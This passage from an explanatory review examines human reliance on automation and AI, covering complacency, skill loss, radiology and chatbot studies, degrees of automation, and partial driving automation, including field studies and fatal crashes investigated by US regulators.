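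Monitoring is harder to score, but *A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* presents a way to try, using a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to the way participants divide their attention. When the researchers applied it to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty. This is some evidence that operators can be complacent even by Moray and Inagaki's test. However, the best pattern of checking in this model was the same whatever the machine's reliability, whereas in the simple calculation a lower error rate makes checking less worthwhile. Whether an operator counts as complacent can thus depend on which penalties the researcher includes.

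### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that a person can do better by relying on AI comes from a trial of breast screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram, and a second read only those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews them together with the trial's earlier reports.

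| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and their reading workload fell by 44%. These results count against the idea that relying on a machine makes people's work worse.

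The benefit to the women is less certain. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening, and that difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have grown so slowly that they would have caused no trouble for years, or ever. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the cancers found would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). It also compared the radiologists' performance while the software was available, so it does not show whether they keep their skill without it, which is a concern in colonoscopy.

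Checking a good machine can also make the result worse. In another randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors would have done better by accepting its answers, so they seem to have relied on it too little. But they could not have known that in advance, and a written case leaves out the work of getting the relevant facts from a patient.

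### Skills people can afford to lose

Defenders of reliance can accept that people lose some skills but deny that the loss always matters. Mental arithmetic is the usual example. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers asked what would follow if people always carried a pocket calculator, and most people with a phone now do. Someone who has become slow at long division has lost very little if her phone is always at hand.

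Any loss from relying on a machine may also be limited to the skill it takes over. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish learned skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft, from basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. They expect people to lose skills they hand over entirely to AI, but think the basic abilities may be more resilient. Their main evidence is that cognitive training improves performance on the practised task but does little for anything else. If the basic abilities depend so little on practice, they may not decline much without it.

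This is an inference from gains to losses, and Cash and colleagues treat it cautiously. Schooling does seem to change basic abilities modestly, and nobody yet knows the effects of offloading that lasts for decades or begins in early childhood. Lenz raises a related concern about the common argument that people will cope with language models because they coped with earlier kinds of offloading, warning against missing a "tipping point". People could have coped well with writing and calculators and still hand over too much to a chatbot, which can do many more kinds of mental work.

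People can safely let a skill go only if the tool will be available when they need it and they will notice when it fails. A calculator largely meets both conditions, but noticing a misplaced decimal point takes some feel for numbers, so people can't give up arithmetic altogether. A partially automated car meets them poorly, because the driver may have to take over at any moment, possibly without warning. A chatbot is usually available, but everyone might miss a lifeless line in its poem.

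People may be worse at noticing failures than they expect. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* reports experiments in which researchers secretly altered information that participants had stored outside their own memory, and the participants rarely noticed. When the researchers added something new, participants often came to remember it as part of the original. The psychologist Lauren Richmond suggested to New Scientist that this happens because, once people have offloaded something, "you almost kind of mentally delete it", which would leave them with nothing to compare the tool's version with.

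### Misjudged costs

A sensible rule can still lead to bad decisions if people misjudge the time and effort involved. Yu and colleagues tested how well 1,237 participants from the United States judged the time that AI saves. They used 24 short tasks at two levels of difficulty, such as naming one Olympic medallist or ten.

The researchers asked 401 people to read the tasks and predict how long each would take them alone and with help. For some the helper was an AI system, and for others it was another participant whom the researchers described as highly intelligent. A second group of 836 people, which overlapped slightly with the first, did the tasks either alone or with a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a hidden timer ran. The researchers excluded wrong and careless answers so that people who did a task badly would not count as fast.

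People expected AI to save them an average of 68.5 seconds per task, compared with 17 seconds for help from an intelligent stranger. They accurately predicted how long they would take working alone, with an average error of less than three seconds. But the tasks took almost a minute longer with AI than they had predicted. AI saved no time overall, though it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. Only three of the 24 tasks, including summarizing a long article, were significantly faster with AI.

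The most striking error was on a logic problem, where people expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer than those who worked alone. The model tended to give long, technical answers that people had to work to understand.

Participants who used AI rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale, and the reduction was significant for 15 of the tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. This partly supports the case for reliance, because a person who uses the chatbot to spare herself effort may be right to do so even when it is no faster, and is mistaken only if she uses it to finish sooner.

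The results may not apply to longer or higher-stakes work, since all the tasks took less than five minutes and the participants had little at stake. GPT-4o is also an old model. A newer one might give clearer answers, but faster responses would hardly help, because GPT-4o replied in about three seconds and people spent most of their time writing prompts and reading the output. Yu and colleagues also fear a feedback loop in which people who overestimate the time AI saves use it more, lose skill and become slower on their own, but they did not follow anyone over time to test this.

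The study measured beliefs about time, but a user deciding whether to check also needs to know how often the machine is wrong, which is surprisingly hard to find out. If she catches 80% of errors and wants to be 95% confident that the machine errs no more than once in 1,000 outputs, she would need about 3,700 checks in a row without finding an error. At a minute each, that would take 62 hours, and hardly anyone does this for a chatbot.

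Someone who stops checking also stops learning about the error rate. If the machine gets worse after an update, or she starts using it for harder tasks, she will keep relying on her old estimate. Participants who used a machine of constant reliability in the study by Parasuraman and colleagues may have done something similar. An occasional check is therefore worth more than the simple calculation implies, because it updates her estimate as well as catching errors.

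### Sensible choices that add up badly

The calculation can also go wrong when the person who decides whether to check bears only part of the risk. A driver who looks at his phone gains free time, while the people in the car ahead share the danger. If he counts only his own risk, he will watch the road less than he should.

The same problem arises with skill across a whole profession. A hospital with 20 radiologists might need at least four who can read scans unaided when the software breaks down or makes strange mistakes. Each radiologist gets better results by using the software every day, and each can reasonably assume that enough colleagues will stay in practice. If all 20 reason this way, the hospital ends up with nobody who can read scans unaided, even though none of them made a foolish choice. It would also have nobody to teach the next trainees, much as Bainbridge feared for plants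 in 1983.

This argument is mostly theoretical, though there are anecdotes from the board game Go, which AI systems now play better than any human. One reader of *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* recalls that AI could not replace the social and cultural exchange between players at their school. A player may improve by studying with a machine but leave the others with fewer people to learn from. A poetry workshop could suffer in the same way if its members brought in drafts that none of them had written.

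An institution can prevent this by requiring practice that no individual would choose, as BEA proposed for pilots. A hospital might reserve some scans for radiologists to read without AI. But at the rates in the Swedish trial, radiologists would find one or two fewer cancers for every 1,000 women whose scans they read this way.

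## The case that the division of work decides the result

The software in the Swedish trial sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious findings, but a radiologist still read every one. A hospital could instead let the same software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them, or hide its marks until the radiologist has formed her own opinion. The software would be just as accurate in each case, but the results could differ a great deal.

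On this third view, whether relying on a machine is reasonable or harmful depends on which steps the machine performs and what the person still does. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) presents the principled division of tasks as a central strategy for developing complex human–machine systems. In the paper's experiment, a computer found and identified a target while the person flying kept control of the weapon's release. People responded faster to a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation.

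### Four stages of a task

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four stages. The examples here apply these stages to poetry generation and automated driving.

| Stage | A car approaching a stalled lorry | A funeral poem |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Detecting the lorry | Collecting facts about the father's life |
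| Analysing it | Estimating the time to impact | Working out which facts matter |
| Choosing | Deciding to brake, not change lanes | Settling on a form, images and words |
| Acting | Applying the brakes | Writing out the lines |

A machine can do more or less of the work within each stage. When choosing, for example, it might offer the person several options, carry out its own choice unless she vetoes it, or decide without her. Researchers say the degree of automation rises when the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage. The stages are fairly independent, so a doctor can accept an automated diagnosis and still choose the treatment herself.

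Under this scheme, a Level 2 car is already highly automated because it performs all four stages of steering and speed control, even though SAE still regards the person as the driver.

Generative AI can also perform all four stages at once, as Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) point out in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*. The person's job then shifts from producing the work to evaluating it, often with little context, according to *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024). But a chatbot's user can change the division of work with every request, whereas a carmaker largely fixes it in advance. The woman with the funeral poem could choose the memories and write the lines herself, then ask the chatbot only where the rhythm is off.

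Pak and colleagues warn that the classic findings on automation come from trained operators doing limited tasks. Nobody yet knows whether these effects will be weaker, stronger or otherwise different among untrained people who use a chatbot for anything they like.

### What happens as the machine does more

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to see how outcomes change as the degree of automation rises. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by each outcome, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

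| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the machine broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped while it worked but left people worse at the task when the automation stopped. Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

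The trade-off looked much stronger in experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in this group. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since a person who still makes the choices has to keep following the situation. However, only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the correlation is weak support for a general rule.

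Onnasch and colleagues also found no safe middle level of automation. Each increase seemed to add some risk, which casts doubt on the common advice to automate halfway. They recommend that the person keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions when being able to take over is important.

The correlations do not show how large the gains and losses were. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. A tiny improvement could count the same as a huge one. The meta-analysis supports the existence of a trade-off but cannot show whether the gains outweigh the losses.

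### The dispute over expert operators

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect, and their performance in failure tasks did not get worse.

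Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the automation, which guided the crews through their procedures, kept working. One would expect such a system to help in an emergency. They also criticized the measure of awareness, which was based on the crews' answers about which readings were important, since an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

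The study had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews also reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning nevertheless kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They had already argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so it is risky to predict control-room performance from simple experiments.

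The objection about the valve is persuasive. A crew whose assistant keeps working is in a very different position from the pilots of Air France 447, whose autopilot disconnected when the trouble began. But the result still matters for design, because it suggests that automation need not leave experts less able to handle a fault if it stays available throughout the emergency. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, likewise found that people in a complex control environment reported a lower workload when they had more automation, even during disruptions. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis had little evidence from real operators, and say it is an open question whether its findings apply to real workplaces.

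### The combined failure rate

Even if automation makes people worse at catching failures, the person and the machine together may still become safer. If *p* is again how often the machine fails and *d* is how often the person catches a failure, the chance that a failure gets through is *p* × (1 − *d*).

| | Machine fails | Person catches | Uncaught failures per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine, attentive person | 1 in 100 | 80% | 2 |
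| Much better machine, less attentive person | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0.7 |
| Slightly better machine, less attentive person | 1 in 200 | 30% | 3.5 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why evidence of complacency is not enough to tell whether the pair has become less safe. The same decline in attention makes the person far worse at catching failures in both cases, but the pair becomes almost three times safer with the much better machine and less safe with the slightly better one.

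The result reverses when the share of failures the person misses grows by a larger factor than the machine's failure rate shrinks. Here she goes from missing 20% to missing 70%, so the machine must become at least 3.5 times more reliable to make up for it. But a machine that fails less than twice in 1,000 uses is safer than the original pair even if she never catches anything.

The formula leaves out several things that can also reverse the result:

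- **More use.** If people use the better machine three times as often, 2.1 failures get through for every 2 that did before.
- **Worse failures.** The remaining failures may be the strange and dangerous ones. If each does three times as much harm on average, the benefit disappears.
- **Wrong corrections.** A person can overrule a machine that was right. With the much better machine, she catches 0.3 failures per 1,000 uses. If she also spoils one correct output in 1,000, the machine would do better without her.

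Failures can also come all at once. If a hospital's software stops working for a week, the radiologists have to read every scan unaided, and the software's usual reliability no longer helps. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that uses an automated checker alongside human experts and decides how much practice to pay for. A better checker makes extra human skill less valuable while the checker is working, so the organization pays for less practice.

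In their numerical example, a better checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. When it first fails, the staff detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% if the organization had used the weaker checker. If detection stayed at these levels throughout every outage, the better checker would have to be out of action more than about 19% of the time to miss more errors overall. In the model, however, the staff start rebuilding their skill immediately, and the gap in detection shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods.

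One error during an outage could destroy the plant even if average performance is good, so Gan and Gan treat a minimum detection rate during outages as a separate goal from keeping average costs low. They also point out that a promise to retrain people is no substitute for a reserve of skill. If training takes four periods to have an effect and 10% of skill is lost in each period, an organization must start with about 37% more skill than it needs. These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate how fast people lose skills in real workplaces.

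### Keeping the person working or removing the need for her

One of two broad ways to improve the combined result is to keep the person working so that she can still catch failures, as many human factors researchers recommend. Examples include shared steering, a tutor that gives hints instead of answers, and legal requirements to practise. Gan and Gan cite a US rule requiring licensed reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning to normal duty.

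The other approach is to make the machine good enough that nobody has to catch its failures. Developers of driverless cars do this, and Bainbridge recommended an automatic response wherever a failure causes damage within seconds. The machine must handle its own failures, for example by bringing the car to a safe stop, because a sleeping passenger cannot take over. Leaving the whole job to the machine is easier with a birthday poem, but it would defeat the purpose for someone who wants to become a poet.

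### Making people think first

Another way to keep the person working is to make her think before she accepts the machine's answer. Psychologists call such a step a cognitive forcing function. Doctors use some, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on AI advice before chatbots were common.

The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it.

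| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Completed the whole task correctly | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing people to think first reduced over-reliance by helping them catch more of the AI's mistakes, but it didn't eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, these people still did much worse than people with no AI. Their overall accuracy was also no better than that of people who saw the suggestion immediately. They seem to have rejected more of the AI's good advice, since the averages imply that when it was right, they chose the right ingredient roughly 67% of the time instead of 72%.

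Someone who accepted every suggestion would have picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, more often than any of these groups. The participants therefore relied on the AI too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right. Cognitive forcing would still be worthwhile where following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice, as it might when choosing the dose of a dangerous drug.

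People also found the forcing designs more complex. The benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of this group that completed the whole task correctly rose from 2% to 11%. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, could be due to chance. A hospital or school that used such prompts might give the most help to people who were already inclined to check.

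Later research suggests that making checks easier may also work. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, review experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand. In another study they review, explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources encouraged people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This fits the calculation of when checking is worth the effort, because a link makes an answer easier to check.

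Welzel and Vincent also studied writing, where there is often no single right answer. Their 47 participants wrote about a short story by O. Henry. The AI provided a complete answer for an analytical task, but only key points and a structure for a creative one. Participants who saw a complete answer reused more of the AI's text. This may mean that people do more of their own writing when the AI does less, although the difference between the tasks could also explain the result.

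The researchers then built a writing tool that shows people, as they write, how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. In a trial with four students, the tool seemed to make them more aware of what they had borrowed, but four people are far too few to show whether it makes anyone's writing more original.

### Four disputed questions

The three views lead to different expectations about four questions of fact:

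1. **Do drivers keep their attention on the road when the car steers?** Bainbridge's argument suggests that their attention will drift even if they mean well. Defenders of reliance would expect many of them to look away mainly when it is safe, while the third view predicts that it depends on what the car still requires them to do. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the existing findings as mixed.
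2. **Does AI make creative work better, and does it make it more alike?** A chatbot could improve each person's poem while making thousands of poems more similar. If the division of work matters most, asking it for criticism should have a different effect from asking it for a finished draft.
3. **Do people lose lasting skills, or fail to learn them?** Defenders of reliance can accept some loss if the tool remains available. The other two views disagree about whether people can use AI regularly and keep their skills, provided they still do the parts that require practice.
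4. **Can people still oversee AI when they rely on it?** If Bainbridge is right, better AI will leave its overseers less able to judge it. Defenders of reliance would answer that better AI also needs less correction, but this helps only if its remaining errors are rare or mild enough. On the third view, oversight could survive if people keep making some of the decisions themselves.

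## What drivers do when the car steers itself

Drivers tend to do more distracting things when the car steers itself, but some are more careful than usual at first. The main evidence comes from two month-long field studies that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarizes both.

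### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

In one study, 29 volunteers from the Boston area drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks in place of their own cars. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and the manuscript version, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), contains the detailed figures. Cameras filmed the drivers, and analysts noted when they were handling a phone, using the car's screen or buttons, eating, grooming or reaching for something. The analysis covered about 139 hours on motorways and similar roads.

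Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B after the first, and group C after both.

| Share of time distracted | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
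| Group B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but more distracted with it in the second half of the month. Group C's drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start. According to IIHS's summary, all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist, but this was true of groups A and B only in the last two weeks.

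The figures for groups A and B also rest on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for one hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes, so a few long spells of eating could have changed the result. Group C's figures are more reliable because it used the system for about 26 hours over the month. However, its difference from driving by hand was statistically significant only in the first two weeks.

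It is hard to say why group C was so different. The researchers had recruited these drivers for their motorway mileage, and emphasized the system's benefits in their training but its limits in the other groups' training. The software had also changed. Reagan and colleagues suggest that people who often drive on roads where the system works well may relax sooner.

Drivers in groups A and C also became more distracted when driving by hand. They may have got used to the car or forgotten about the cameras, so the automation might not explain the whole increase. People sometimes cite IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) as a second source for the same claim, but its results for ten Volvo drivers come from an earlier analysis of group A, and IIHS later corrected errors in the data.

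These results fit Bainbridge's expectation that attention will drift, but they don't rule out the more favourable view that drivers look away mainly when it is safe. The published comparisons don't separate driving on empty roads from driving in heavy traffic, so a driver who ate on a clear, straight road counts the same as one who ate while a lorry was merging.

### How Tesla drivers learned the warnings

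The other study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they covered a little over 12,000 miles using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or roughly one every three miles.

At that time, Autopilot monitored the driver's attention only by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected no force for a short time, it displayed a reminder with a flashing blue light. The driver could clear the reminder by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or moving a dial on the wheel. If the driver did none of these, the warnings grew louder and more urgent until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

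The drivers soon learned how much time they had to respond before a warning escalated. They typically responded within about three seconds, and only 72 of the warnings escalated. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders per mile rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The fall in escalations therefore doesn't show that the drivers were becoming more attentive.

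But the video showed that in the ten seconds before and after a reminder, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after clearing a reminder as the month went on. They had learned from the system to nudge the wheel, which they could do without looking up.

However, the number of warnings is a poor measure of inattention. In about half of the cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect it. The lockouts, the most extreme cases, also came from very few people, with one driver accounting for 12 of the 16. Because the study did not compare Autopilot with driving by hand, it is better evidence of how people adapted to the reminders than of how much Autopilot distracted them.

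### Taking over, second by second

Suppose a car has stopped in the lane ahead and the automation has not detected it. The driver has to do four things:

1. **Notice it.** She has to be looking at the road, and long enough to see the car.
2. **Understand it.** From far away, a stopped car looks much like a moving one. The main clue is that it grows larger as she approaches.
3. **Decide.** She can brake or change lanes, but to change lanes safely she needs to know what is beside and behind her.
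4. **Act.** She has to get her foot to the brake or turn the wheel, and the car then needs time to respond.

Most experiments measure the total time from an alert to the driver's first action. The average across studies is 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), but the averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies to find out what affects this time. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and when the alert used sound or vibration. They were slower if they had been holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

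At 75 mph, a car travels about 110 feet per second, so it covers roughly 300 feet between the takeover alert and the average driver's first response. Braking hard to a stop on a dry, level road takes about another 210 feet. The alert therefore has to sound when the obstacle is more than 500 feet away, or between four and five seconds ahead, for the driver to stop in time. If it sounds three seconds before impact, the driver might still be able to swerve but cannot stop.

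Martens and Zhang (2020) summarize the same meta-analysis in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, and warn that some individuals are much slower than the averages and that the slowest are the ones who crash. Participants also knew that they were in an experiment. A driver can also take over quickly but badly, for example by swerving into the next lane without checking it.

At Level 2, the driver may get no alert to take over. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links alerts to takeover times about 65% shorter. Without an alert, takeover time is counted from when the hazard appears, and a driver who is looking elsewhere may never react. Takeovers without an alert are also harder to measure on real roads. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) measured the driver's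 first action relative to the moment the system disengaged, because many takeovers had no alert to time from.

Drivers who are watching the road may still not step in. In *Do you trust me?*, a hidden experimenter in the back seat controlled a car that participants believed was automated. After a couple of hours on public roads, most of them did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, but not intervening may also have been sensible, since the car was already avoiding the hazard. The experiment didn't test what they would have done if the car had driven straight on.

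### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

The best record of a failed takeover comes from a crash in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain motorways, hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane at night, killing the Honda's driver. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last half-minute before the crash.

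| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 | The car warned the driver that he had been looking away for at least five seconds |
| About 12 | The road gave a clear view of the stopped Honda from here on |
| 8 | The car warned him again |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | He looked at the central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | He looked at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | He looked at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | He looked at the road |
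| 1.2 to 0.2 | He looked at the screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | He looked at the road |

The Ford hit the Honda at about 75 mph. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid it. The driver later told police that he had often looked at the screen for directions to a charging station. Another driver had come upon the same Honda a little earlier and changed lanes in time.

The driver looked at the road three times in the last five seconds, but never for more than 0.4 seconds. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. This result resembles Bainbridge's problem of rare failures.

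The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and attributed it to over-reliance on the automation. It based this on his long glances away, the two earlier warnings and evidence that he understood the system. The inference is reasonable, but people also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand, and one crash isn't enough to tell whether he would have watched the road more if he had been steering.

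He may also have misjudged what the car could do. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual contained general warnings about the cruise control but did not mention this limit. He was unlikely to have discovered it through thousands of miles of ordinary motorway driving.

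The other crash happened a week later in Philadelphia, where a Mach-E using BlueCruise struck two stopped cars and killed both of their drivers. The NTSB again found over-reliance, but the Mach-E's driver was also impaired by alcohol, and possibly further by cannabis, and was driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. She was probably using her phone as well. With so many causes, it is hard to tell from this crash how much the automation contributed.

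### Whether it shows up in crash rates

If partial automation distracts drivers, it may cause some crashes, but it may also prevent others by keeping the car in its lane and at a safe distance. Safety depends on the combined failure rate of driver and car, which only crash data can show.

IIHS (2024) and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. HLDI compared insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with different equipment. Those with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further benefit. BMW's partial automation also did not significantly reduce claims beyond what the other features had achieved.

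Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then looked at police-reported crashes in 17 states, restricted to the types that partial automation might prevent. At first the results looked good for Nissan:

| Nissan Rogues with | Front-to-rear crashes, compared with unequipped Rogues |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | −49% |
| The same plus adaptive cruise control | −54% |
| ProPILOT Assist | −62% |

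But the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use it. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only when there is a vehicle ahead to follow. Something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible.

Better headlights were one possible explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. For BMWs, Cicchino could study only crashes in which a car left its lane, because the BMWs with partial automation also had a better system for preventing front-to-rear crashes. She found no significant effect of partial automation on the crashes she studied.

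These studies do not show that partial automation is harmful, and they could easily miss a modest effect in either direction. None of the data included whether the system was on at the time of the crash, and most drivers use it only occasionally. If a driver used it for a tenth of her miles and it raised or lowered her crashes on those miles by 20%, her total would change by only 2%. The cars were also old models, and newer systems may perform better.

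### What Tesla's safety figures compare

Tesla's own figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name, look much more favourable (Teslarati, *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15*, 2026). Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag deploys.

| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas with Full Self-Driving engaged | 5.1 to 5.7 million |
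| Teslas driven by hand, with safety features such as emergency braking | About 2.1 million |
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | About 699,000 |

Tesla often presents this as about seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. But Teslas driven by hand already do three times better than that average, so much of the gap must come from the cars, their drivers, the roads they use or the way Tesla counts crashes. Teslas using Full Self-Driving have about 2.4 to 2.7 times fewer major collisions than other Teslas.

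This second comparison is fairer, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of the system. Owners decide when to switch it on, and they may use it more on easy roads or in good weather. People who pay for it may also drive differently from those who don't. A better test would compare the same drivers on similar roads with and without the system, ideally after randomly assigning who got it.

The figures also describe the software with a human supervising it. When a driver brakes for a hazard that the car has missed, the crash she prevents never enters the record. The figures are therefore some evidence that the driver and software together can be safe even if her attention slips somewhat. This supports the defenders of reliance, but the figures cannot show that it would be safe for her to stop watching.

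### The American investigations

In March 2026 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, escalated one of its several investigations into Tesla. It covers 3.2 million cars and could lead to a recall. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the agency is examining nine crashes in which the self-driving feature failed to alert drivers quickly in fog, glare or other poor visibility. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of them. A separate NHTSA evaluation of traffic violations, such as running red lights, covers about 2.88 million Teslas and was still open in June 2026, according to Electrek.

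NHTSA has also opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance, with about two dozen reported deaths, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*.

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further crash reports filed with NHTSA. Tesla reported 264 crashes involving driver assistance in September 2026, the highest monthly total in Electrek's count, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*.

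These totals are a poor guide to which carmaker's system is safest. Tesla accounted for about 85% of the Level 2 crash reports that NHTSA received between July 2021 and December 2025. But most of its reports came from cars that sent data to the company automatically, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. The totals also aren't adjusted for the number of miles people drive with each system.

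### Engaged does not mean responsible

Carmakers must report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A car going 71 mph covers more than half a mile in that time, and the driver could switch the system off, fall asleep or take over before the crash. A report that lists the system as "engaged" therefore does not show what caused the crash.

| Crash | Was the system on? | What investigators or police have reported about the cause |
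|---|---|---|
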